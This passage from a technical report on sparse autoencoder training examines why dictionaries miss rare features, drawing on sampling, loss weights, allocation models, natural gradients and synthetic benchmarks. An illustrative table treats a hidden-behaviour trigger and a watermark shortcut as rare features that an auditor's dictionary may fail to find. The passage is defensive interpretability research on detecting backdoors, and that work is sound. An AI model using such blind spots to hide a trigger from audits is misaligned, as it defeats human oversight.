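The rescaling is an importance weight that makes the estimate unbiased. Drawing long rows more often keeps the variance low, because a row's contribution to $A^\top A$ grows with the square of its length. Frieze and colleagues prove that the probability of the error exceeding $\theta\|A\|_F^2$ is at most $1/(\theta^2 s)$. With 10,000 draws, the chance that it exceeds a tenth of the rows' total squared length is at most 1%, however many rows the matrix has. *Fast Length-Squared Sampling for Positive-Semidefinite Matrices* (2026) still describes the method as one of the most widely used in randomised matrix computation.

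The guarantee does little to protect rare features, because it measures error against the total squared length of all activations. An approximation could completely miss the earlier example's 100 shortcut activations in a million and stay well within the bound, provided their squared length is average. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) describes an improvement that draws a few columns, subtracts what they explain and then samples by the squared length of what remains. A similar method for an SAE would sample activations by their current reconstruction error.

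An accurate second-moment matrix is also not enough to find a sparse dictionary. Suppose two-dimensional activations lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. Rotating all four points by 45 degrees changes the directions a sparse dictionary should learn, but it does not change the second-moment matrix.

Without importance weights, sampling activations in proportion to their squared norm can severely distort SAE training. At equal relative error, an activation's squared-error loss already grows with $\|x\|^2$, so this sampling makes its influence on the training objective grow with roughly $\|x\|^4$. An activation ten times as long as another then counts about 10,000 times as much. By this rough rule, the long first-token activation in GPT-2 small would go from about 60% of the total influence in a 64-token text to more than 99%.

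### Sampling by gradient norm

The variance formula suggests drawing each training example in proportion to the length of its gradient, but calculating every gradient to decide which examples to use would take more computation than it saves. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, found an upper bound on the gradient's length that needs only one forward pass. Their program draws a large batch uniformly, scores each example with this bound and picks a smaller batch in proportion to the scores. It weights the chosen examples to keep the average gradient unchanged, and it samples this way only when the expected reduction in variance is large enough.

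With equal training time, the method reduced test error compared with uniform sampling from 8.7% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and from 34% to 32% on the harder CIFAR-100. When a pretrained network was fine-tuned to recognise indoor scenes, half an hour of training gave an error of 28.1% instead of 33.7%. Drawing examples in proportion to their loss was less reliable. It increased the variance early in training and slowed learning in a test on handwritten digits.

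These savings in computing time are for classifiers, and an SAE's gradients have a different form. For one activation, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the decoder matrix has length $2\,\|x-\hat{x}\|\,\|z\|$. If both the error and the latent values grow in proportion to the activation's norm, this length grows with the norm squared. Sampling activations by gradient norm could therefore be close to sampling them by squared norm. It would also give a low score to activations on which no latent fires, because they give the decoder directions no gradient, and those activations may be the ones that contain a feature the dictionary is missing.

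More recent work on language models often selects or weights data to change what the model learns. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts ten such methods into one training framework. For two language models, methods that kept updating their selection during training scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, than training on all the data did. Some of these methods use gradients to estimate how useful each example is. A better test score is a good reason to choose a different target for a language model, but an auditor can't infer from it which features a dictionary would gain or lose.

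### When weights lose their effect

The importance-sampling identity concerns single training steps, and weights that alter every step may still have no effect on the final model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings were indistinguishable in effect from no weighting. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

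The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes over the data, but its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle under the more extreme weights. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect. Removing examples of one class also had a lasting effect, which Byrd and Lipton could not reverse by weighting the loss.

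Their explanation is that a network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others. For example, suppose a model must predict 100 data points with a single number, and 99 of them equal 0 while one equals 1. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.01. If the last point has a weight of 99, the best prediction becomes 0.5. A model that can store a separate prediction for each point will predict 0 and 1 exactly, whatever the weights.

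Later theory supports this account. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, weights affect how fast it trains but not the final direction of its boundary. When the classes overlap, the weights help determine the solution. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a similar result for squared error, the loss that SAEs use. They also trained a linear model with 784 inputs on six images of handwritten digits. With little or no regularisation, weighted and unweighted training reached the same parameters. With strong regularisation, the model could no longer fit the images exactly, and the weights changed the parameters it reached.

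### Whether the result applies to sparse dictionaries

An SAE is much closer to the model with a single number than to the one that stores every point. It has to rebuild each activation from a few shared directions, and it has far fewer directions than training examples. The 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 was trained on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 for each latent. Some error always remains, and weights affect where it falls. SAE training also usually makes few passes over its data, while Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of weights disappear only after many passes. Their result therefore gives little reason to expect weights to stop mattering in an SAE.

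Research on simpler models that cannot fit their data supports the same conclusion. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, show that a model which cannot represent the true function needs importance weighting to find the best approximation for the target distribution. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) illustrates this by fitting a cubic curve with training inputs centred on 0.8 and test inputs centred on 0. Weighting helps a quadratic model but is unnecessary for a cubic one.

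Choosing the right size for the weights is harder. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) studied retraining only the last layer of a classifier on data that the layer often cannot separate. If 20% of examples belong to the rare class, the usual weight on each of them is 4, the ratio of the class frequencies. In their theoretical model, a layer with one input for every five training examples needs a weight of 7 to make the two classes' error rates equal. With two inputs for every five examples, no finite weight is enough. These numbers won't carry over to SAEs directly, but they suggest that inverse-frequency weights are not necessarily right when capacity is limited.

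Weights could also affect an SAE less than the single-number model implies. A dictionary with spare latents might eventually learn a rare feature under any reasonable weighting, and extra weight would only speed this up. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses a model that multiplies two trainable matrices, much as an SAE multiplies directions by latent values. The model has enough dimensions to fit its data exactly, so weights change the order in which it learns distinctions but not the final result. In the paper's experiment with a small image classifier, two digits had 100 training images each and two had 10 each. Ordinary training separated the common digits from each other by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. Weighted training made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

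The order in which an SAE learns features might permanently affect which ones it finds. By the time a rare feature's gradients add up, the latents that could have learned it may already represent common features or be dead. None of these experiments trained a sparse dictionary, so they don't show how often this happens.

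## Which features win a place in a limited dictionary

Even when the training sample contains plenty of examples of a rare feature, all the latents may go to other features, leaving none for the rare one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as dividing latents among features. They adapted the mathematics from Brill (2024), *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, who used it to explain why a neural network's error falls steadily as the network grows. Their model describes the best dictionary of a given size, which real training may not reach.

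### The allocation model

Suppose feature $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of activations and the dictionary devotes $n_i$ latents to it. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss on that feature when it is present. With $N$ latents in total, the best dictionary solves

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots} \; \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

For the loss to split into one term per feature, each latent must fire only when one particular feature is present, and its decoder direction must lie within the space that feature occupies. The spaces of different features must also be orthogonal. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error is then the sum of the squared errors on the features present, and the sparsity penalty adds up in the same way.

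Feature directions overlap in a real network, so the assumption that they are at right angles can't hold exactly. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this and make the assumption for convenience.

In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction and adds a vector of length one whenever it is present. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss each time it occurs. One latent reconstructs the feature perfectly, leaving only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, so a second latent would not help. A latent for feature $i$ therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency. Since $1-\lambda$ is the same for every feature, the best dictionary of $N$ latents has one for each of the $N$ most frequent features.

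If the $i$-th most frequent feature has frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss from missing features falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the dictionary size. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a dictionary ten times as large cuts that loss to about a third. Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, where dictionaries learned concepts roughly in order of frequency.

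*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) had already applied similar reasoning to networks themselves. It defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that the network devotes to it. At the optimum, every partly represented feature would benefit equally from a little more capacity, and features that would benefit less get none. In the paper's toy network, the benefit depends on a feature's importance, meaning its coefficient in the correct answer. A feature can therefore be missing from the activations before anyone trains a dictionary, but then the network can't use it either.

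### Correlated features can share a latent

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested an SAE with a single latent on two features. The features were at right angles and occurred independently, in 25% and 20% of activations. As the allocation model predicts, the latent matched the more frequent one. The less frequent feature was captured only in part, by the decoder bias, a constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. The bias included that feature's direction with a length of 0.2. For a missing feature of length one that occurs with probability $p$, such a constant lowers the loss from $p$ to $p(1-p)$, which makes almost no difference when $p$ is small.

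The result changed when the features were correlated. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, in a fifth of the first one's appearances, the latent pointed mostly along the first feature but included a component of the second about a quarter as large. When each feature was less likely to occur if the other was present, that component was negative. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, and it breaks the assumption that each latent represents one feature. Hedging happens because reconstructing two features imperfectly can produce a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

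One experiment measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs, continuing training and checking how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. The movement was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was much smaller at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested, but still more than expected by chance.

The correlation between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds could cause hedging. In a small dictionary trained on whole-image activations, one latent could combine the bird with the water behind it. An auditor might label that latent "waterbird" and not suspect a background shortcut.

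### Features that can absorb many latents

Some features need more than one direction. For example, language models represent the days of the week roughly as points around a circle. Latent values can't be negative, so a dictionary whose latents lie along the circle's two axes needs four of them, pointing up, down, left and right, to reach every point. On a circle of radius 1, a point halfway between two of these directions needs latent values that add up to 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it needs a value of only 1. The L1 penalty grows with the sum of the latent values, so adding latents reduces it. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents, each covering a short arc.

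A common feature of this kind could absorb latents that would otherwise represent rarer ones. To analyse this, Michaud and colleagues assume that $L_i(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$ for every feature, so a small $\beta$ means that the loss falls slowly but keeps falling. At the optimum, one more latent must lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes. Setting $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ equal for all features gives

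$$n_i \propto p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)}$$

Rarer features get fewer latents, and a feature gets none if it is so rare that its share would be less than one latent. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds about five times as many features.

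One such feature can be enough to cause this. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most frequent feature could keep absorbing latents. The others needed one latent each, and their frequencies fell as $i^{-1.5}$. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, a simulated dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the most frequent feature.

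A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Let $n$ be the number of latents on the common feature and $D$ the number of other features found, with $n + D$ equal to 100 million. For $\beta = 0.05$, one more latent is equally useful in either place when

$$0.05\,n^{-1.05} = D^{-1.5}$$

which gives a $D$ of about 2.9 million. Most of the latents on the common feature contribute very little. Taking away half of them would raise the loss on that feature only from 40% to 41% of its value with a single latent.

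### Whether real dictionaries lose features this way

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like the simulation, because nobody knows the true $\alpha$ or $\beta$. To estimate $\alpha$, they sorted the latents of a few Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpret as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative. Any positive $\beta$ would then exceed $\alpha$, and the number of features found would keep pace with the number of latents. The slopes are weak evidence either way, since latents don't correspond one-to-one to features and the frequencies of rarer features may fall faster.

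Michaud and colleagues' estimates of $\beta$ depend on the shape of the feature. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and 10,000 latents were not enough for the loss to level off. When the points also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They consider varying length more realistic, because features can vary in strength, and think this is probably the best argument against the worrying scenario.

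If thousands of latents represented one feature, they would also have to point in nearly the same directions. Few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries had such close neighbours. A dictionary for Inception-v1, an older image classifier, had considerably more, though training with an L1 penalty can also produce close neighbours that are simply duplicates.

Later work on Llama-3.1-8B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), suggests that real features take more latents than they need. The researchers trained five SAE designs on one of the model's layers and studied concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. For each concept, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the chosen latents reconstructed the concept's activations. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number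 of dimensions that the concept occupies. When the concept was years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

The improvement eventually leveled off, so these concepts did not use an unlimited number of latents. But the dictionaries were only 8 or 16 times as wide as the layer, which is far fewer than 100 million latents, and Bhalla and colleagues did not count how many rare features were missing.

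The problem may also be worse at some layers than at others. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, compared 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of two models. The benefit of a wider dictionary varied between layers, and the geometry of a layer's activations predicted part of this variation. In experiments with artificial data, the number of dimensions in which the data varied locally determined how fast reconstruction improved with width. They measured total reconstruction error, so we can't tell from the results which features the extra latents represent.

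### Adding feature size and loss weights

Michaud and colleagues' basic ranking gives every feature the same size and every activation the same weight. The extension below, which is new to this report, lets both vary. No experiment has tested it directly.

Let $a$ be the size of a feature, meaning the length of the vector it adds to an activation, and let $w$ be the weight of that activation in the loss. Let $s$ be the sparsity cost of the latent that fires, which is 1 if the penalty counts firing latents and $a$ if it adds up their values. Assume that a single latent would rebuild the feature exactly. Giving feature $i$ a latent then lowers the average loss by

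$$G_i = p_i \, E\left[\,w\,(a^2 - \lambda s) \mid \text{feature } i \text{ is present}\,\right]$$

The best dictionary consists of the $N$ features with the largest gains, provided that these gains are positive. Because the gain depends on the square of a feature's size, doubling the size raises the gain as much as quadrupling the frequency, if the sparsity cost is negligible.

If a feature is so small that $a^2$ is always below its sparsity penalty $\lambda s$, the gain is negative for every positive weight. Applying the weight only to the reconstruction error would change this, because the bracketed expression becomes $wa^2 - \lambda s$, which is positive for a large enough $w$.

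Corrected weighting leaves every gain unchanged, so the original ranking returns. A rare feature still ranks below common ones of the same size. Within this model, the dictionary will include it only with uncorrected oversampling (or an equivalent loss weight) or more latents.

### An example with four latents

Suppose a dictionary for a bird classifier has four latents and six features to choose from, with $\lambda = 0$. Each activation contains at most one feature. The features include a photographer's watermark, a trigger for hidden behaviour, and an offset that makes a few activations extremely long. The frequencies, sizes and relevance weights are invented for illustration.

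| Feature | Frequency | Size | Gain, uniform weights | Relevance weight | Gain, relevance weights | Gain, weights of $1/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Texture | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Water | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Watermark | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.0225 | 2 | 0.045 | 2.25 |
| Trigger | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| High-norm offset | 0.02 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 100 |

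With uniform weights, the dictionary's latents represent the offset, shape, texture and water. The dictionary accounts for 99.1% of the total squared length of the activations, but it has no latent for the watermark or the trigger. Corrected weighting gives the same result.

With relevance weights, the dictionary includes the watermark instead of water. Water could plausibly get a low weight in a real classifier, because removing it may barely change the output when the bird's shape is enough to determine the label. An auditor who weighted by relevance could therefore lose the latent for the shortcut she was looking for. The trigger could get a weight of zero if the relevance estimate measured the effect on the bird label and the trigger affected something else.

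Weights of $1/p$ cancel the frequencies and leave only the squared sizes. The offset, trigger and watermark get latents, while shape, texture and water tie for the last one. To set these weights, the designer must know how common each feature is, but she usually trains the dictionary to find that out. A real pool would also contain many extremely rare patterns that matter to nobody, and each would get the same priority for a latent as an equally large feature that occurs in a third of all activations.

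Changing activation norms does not always change which features the dictionary learns. Scaling every activation to length one, as Gao and colleagues do, reduces the offset's gain from 2.00 to 0.02. That is still above the watermark's new gain of 0.01, so the same four features get latents. Excluding the long activations would free a latent for the watermark, but the dictionary would then lack the offset.

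If we start again from uniform weights, the watermark would need about 4.4 times its original weight to overtake water, and the trigger would need about 111 times. A larger dictionary would also find them, with the fifth latent going to the watermark and the sixth to the trigger. In a realistic dictionary, a rare feature may be much further from the cut-off. If features are equally large and their frequencies fall as $i^{-1.5}$, a dictionary must be about 22 times as large to find a feature 100 times rarer than the rarest one already found. Raising that feature's weight a little more than 100-fold would also get it into the dictionary, but another feature would be lost.

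Reducing the weight of a common feature could help the dictionary find many more rare ones. In the earlier calculation with 100 million latents, cutting the weight of activations with the common feature to a hundredth, while leaving the other weights unchanged, raises the number of other features found from about 2.9 million to about 43 million. The loss on the common feature rises only from 40% to 41% of its value with a single latent.

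Weighting is less precise for real activations than in these examples, because real activations usually contain several features at once. Each weight applies to a whole activation, so a higher weight for water patches also increases the weight on boats, reeds and anything else that appears in them. With TopK, a feature that always occurs alongside $k$ or more larger ones may gain little from any weight, because the larger features can use all $k$ active latents.

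### Rare features also learn more slowly

A feature that has a latent in the best dictionary may still not get one if training ends too soon. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a feature's frequency affects how fast it is learned. Since a latent's decoder direction gets a gradient only when the latent fires, the average gradient for an isolated feature present with probability $p$ is proportional to $p$. Under ordinary gradient descent, the trigger in the example would take 3,000 times as long as shape to reach the same percentage reduction in error.

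The natural gradient can remove this difference. It is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in each parameter alters the probabilities the model assigns to data. Changing the decoder direction of a rarely active latent has little effect on those probabilities, so the natural gradient gives that direction a larger update.

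Vafaii and colleagues prove this for a dictionary whose latents are either on or off. The dictionary estimates the probability that each latent is on for a given activation. Let $W$ be the decoder matrix and $W^*$ the decoder with the lowest loss on the current batch. Let $M$ be the matrix that records how often each pair of latents is on together, averaged over the batch, with each latent's own frequency on the diagonal. For very small steps with learning rate $\eta$, their Theorem 4.2 gives

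$$\text{ordinary gradient:}\quad \frac{dW}{dt} = -\eta\,(W - W^*)\,M$$

$$\text{natural gradient:}\quad \frac{dW}{dt} = -\eta\,(W - W^*)$$

With the ordinary gradient, the slowest direction takes at least $p_{\max}/p_{\min}$ times as long to converge as the fastest, where $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest frequencies among the latents. The natural gradient shrinks every error by the same factor, $e^{-\eta t}$, however rare the feature.

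The theorem assumes that the noise in the activations is Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction. It also holds the batch and the estimated latent probabilities fixed while the decoder changes. $M$ must be invertible and equal to the corresponding matrix under the model's prior, which contains the frequencies expected before seeing the data. If the two matrices differ by at most a fraction $\epsilon$ in every direction, learning is at least $1-\epsilon$ times as fast as in the ideal case.

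That last condition is hard to meet for rare features. If a feature occurs once in 10,000 activations, a batch of 4,096 has a 66% chance of containing no example of it. In a batch with one example, the feature's frequency is about 2.4 times its true value. A prior that is correct on average will therefore match almost no individual batch, though the differences can average out over many small steps.

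Most SAEs train with Adam, which reduces the difference in speed. In a simplified analysis with known latent values, Vafaii and colleagues show that the fastest and slowest directions still differ in speed by a factor of at least $\sqrt{p_{\max}/p_{\min}}$. For shape and the trigger, this bound is about 55 instead of 3,000.

Under the same assumptions, corrected oversampling can also help a dictionary learn rare features faster, a benefit that the ranking of gains doesn't capture. Drawing a rare feature 100 times as often and dividing its loss by 100 leaves its average gradient unchanged but cuts the gradient's variance by a factor of 100. Near the optimum, Adam then takes steps about ten times as large for that feature, so its latent learns about ten times as fast.

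Research on language models also finds that Adam helps with rare items. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), ordinary gradient descent made less progress than Adam on rare classes, both in a transformer and in a simple linear classifier. Gradient descent still learned every class quickly when the training examples were nearly at right angles to one another, so imbalance alone did not cause the problem. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that ignores the size of each gradient entry. With a large vocabulary, sign descent outperforms gradient descent if the frequency of the word ranked $i$ falls as $1/i$ or more slowly, but does worse if frequencies fall faster.

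Designers can apply a similar correction to an ordinary TopK SAE. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) multiplies the decoder gradient by the inverse of $M + \varepsilon I$, where $M$ now contains averages of products of latent values and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. In a test with planted features, the correction raised the average cosine similarity between these features and their matched latents from 0.167 to 0.480. The constant limits the benefit for the rarest features, because an isolated latent whose average squared value is $m$ learns at a speed proportional to $m/(m+\varepsilon)$, which is small when $m$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$.

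Vafaii and colleagues also report better recovery of rare features in experiments on synthetic data. But their theorem concerns latents that already respond to a feature, and doesn't explain how a latent starts responding to one. Natural gradients also don't change which decoder $W^*$ has the lowest loss. In the example with four latents and uniform weights, they could speed up learning of the decoder directions for the offset, shape, texture and water, but the lowest-loss dictionary would still have no latent for the trigger.

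## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so nobody can count how many a dictionary misses. With synthetic data, researchers choose a set of directions to be the features, decide how often and how strongly each one occurs, and add them up to make artificial activations. After training a dictionary on these activations, they can check which of the features it found.

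### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard generator of this kind. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, each with its own random direction. To make one activation, the program draws a normally distributed number for every feature. Feature $i$ fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which the program sets so that this happens with probability $p_i$. Weak correlations between the numbers make some features tend to occur together. Each firing feature then gets a size $c_i$, and the activation is

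$$a = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, with length one, and $b$ is a constant offset. About 34 features fire in an average activation.

The frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, falling as a power of rank with exponent 0.5, from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. Average sizes vary much less, between 4 and 5. In the allocation model from the previous section, the gain from giving a feature a latent is about 1,250 times as large for the most common feature as for the rarest, and frequency accounts for a factor of 800.

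Two-thirds of the features also belong to hierarchies, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature can fire only when its parent does, and features with the same parent never fire together. The program raises the original probabilities to compensate for the firings these rules remove.

### What the recovery scores measure

The main recovery score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs latents with features one to one and averages how well their directions agree:

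$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features and $w_j$ is a latent's decoder direction. The benchmark's standard dictionary has only 4,096 latents, so at least 12,288 features have no latent of their own. The formula averages over only the 4,096 pairs, so a dictionary could get a perfect score with three-quarters of the features missing.

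The second score, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it. It combines precision (the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent fires). In the benchmark's standard version, it also leaves out features that no latent matches.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used these scores to compare five SAE designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own, had the best latents, with an F1 of up to 0.88, but their reconstructions were poor. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts what each one explains, had the best reconstructions but low recovery scores. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 of 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to detect those features almost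 perfectly.

The results provide little evidence about rare features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that very rare features are difficult to learn, but they do not report scores by frequency. In one experiment, they lowered all the firing probabilities by the same factor, and the designs ranked much as before. However, the relative frequencies did not change, so common features kept the same advantage over rare ones. The rarest feature occurs in one activation in 2,000, or about 100,000 times in the benchmark's 200 million training examples, which is not very rare by the standards of a safety audit.

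### Recovery when frequencies vary widely

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of feature frequencies, from about 6% down to three in a million. It used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each dictionary 3,200 latents, so a shortage of latents could not explain any missing features. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

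All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so this measure did not show that TopK had found several times as many features. If TopK found exactly the most frequent 43% of the features, its cut-off was a frequency of about one in 1,100. Features below that cut-off make up more than half of the total but only 1.4% of feature occurrences.

In a second dataset, every feature had the same frequency, 0.6%. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, which suggests that unequal frequencies caused most of its failures in the first dataset. The other designs did even worse than before. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, so something other than rarity must have caused its failures. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on the number of firing latents leaves fewer alternative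 ways to reconstruct the activations during training.

### Giving every feature a latent

Vafaii and colleagues used a dictionary with 16,384 latents on data from the SynthSAEBench generator, one latent for each feature, so their scores cover every feature. Their score for rare features, Rare F1, is the average F1 over the least frequent quarter of features. In their experiments, BatchTopK's MCC was about 0.73 with 4,096 latents and 0.54 with 16,384, even though the smaller dictionary had to leave out most of the features.

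The paper's own method, BeFOND, has no encoder. For each activation, it guesses which latents are on and repeatedly revises the guess. When one latent accounts for part of the activation, that part no longer counts as evidence for overlapping latents. This is called explaining away. BeFOND then updates the decoder with the natural gradient, which in theory lets it learn rare features as fast as common ones. The "mean-field" baseline also revises its guesses but trains its decoder with Adam.

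| Method | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
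| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |

The first seven rows are averages over three runs, and the modified versions had one run each. The modifications keep latents in use. The modified BatchTopK first keeps each latent's strongest positive value in a batch, then fills the remaining places with the largest of the other values. The other two designs periodically reset inactive latents to directions that the dictionary reconstructs badly. All three also have retuned sparsity targets and a different learning-rate schedule.

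These changes raised JumpReLU's score on the rarest quarter of features from 0.19 to 0.73 without any change to the sampling rule or the loss weights. So in this dataset, much of the trouble with rare features came from the training recipe. Matching pursuit and the modified Matryoshka SAE detected the rarest quarter slightly better than the average feature. Matching pursuit did well here despite its low recovery scores with 4,096 latents, so a design's ranking can depend on whether there are enough latents for all the features.

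Vafaii and colleagues ran separate ablations of inference and learning. For inference, they switched off the interactions between overlapping latents and retrained dictionaries of 4,096 latents. This reduced performance most when the features were represented in fewer dimensions, which makes their directions overlap more. With 256 dimensions, MCC was 0.28 without the interactions and 0.69 with only the interactions that let latents suppress one another. This is good evidence that explaining away helps to separate overlapping features, but the experiment did not measure rare features on their own.

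In the learning ablation, the method with natural gradients for both inference and learning reached a Rare F1 of 0.28 after 1,000 updates, by which time the rarest feature had appeared only about 1,000 times in training. Two versions that learned the decoder with ordinary gradients had still not reached that score after 100,000 updates. One of them kept the natural gradient for inference, so better inference alone was not enough to match the full method.

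However, Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so the versions also differ in learning rate and other settings. Ordinary gradient descent is also a weak baseline, since most SAEs are trained with Adam. The mean-field baseline does use Adam and scored 0.73 on the rarest quarter, compared with 0.95 for BeFOND, but it also uses a different inference method. The ablations therefore suggest that natural-gradient learning helps, but they don't show how much it contributes to the final score.

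The dataset may also favour BeFOND, whose latents are either on or off. Vafaii and colleagues disabled the benchmark's rule that makes a feature's size depend on its parent's, so feature sizes vary less.

### Importance weights in the studied model

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny network to compress 32 input features, each active 5% of the time, into 8 dimensions and then restore them. The loss weighted errors on feature $i$ by $0.9^i$, so each feature had 10% less weight than the one before. The trained network represented the first 22 features well and completely dropped the last 10, each of which had less than a tenth of the first feature's weight.

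All the features were equally frequent, so the weights alone determined which ones the network represented. These weights were part of the studied network's loss, and no dictionary was involved yet. The network doesn't represent the 10 dropped features, so they don't count as missing features in the sense used here, and no sampling rule or loss weight for a dictionary could recover them.

Bal then trained dictionaries with 128 latents on the network's activations, without importance weights. A TopK dictionary with four active latents had a close match for all 22 remaining features in each of three runs. A dictionary with 13 active latents had about 34 times lower reconstruction error but matched only 11% of the features, so choosing by reconstruction error would favor the dictionary that found fewer features.

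A close match in direction can also be misleading. In the better dictionary, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, although their cosine similarity with it was above 0.999. The network had stored some pairs of features, such as 1 and 8, in opposite directions. One latent matched both features because Bal, like SynthSAEBench, ignored the sign of the similarity. But a latent can fire for only one of two opposite features, so this one could not be used to detect feature 8. The problem should be much smaller in SynthSAEBench, where random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never opposite.

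### Two hundred dictionaries without a full recovery

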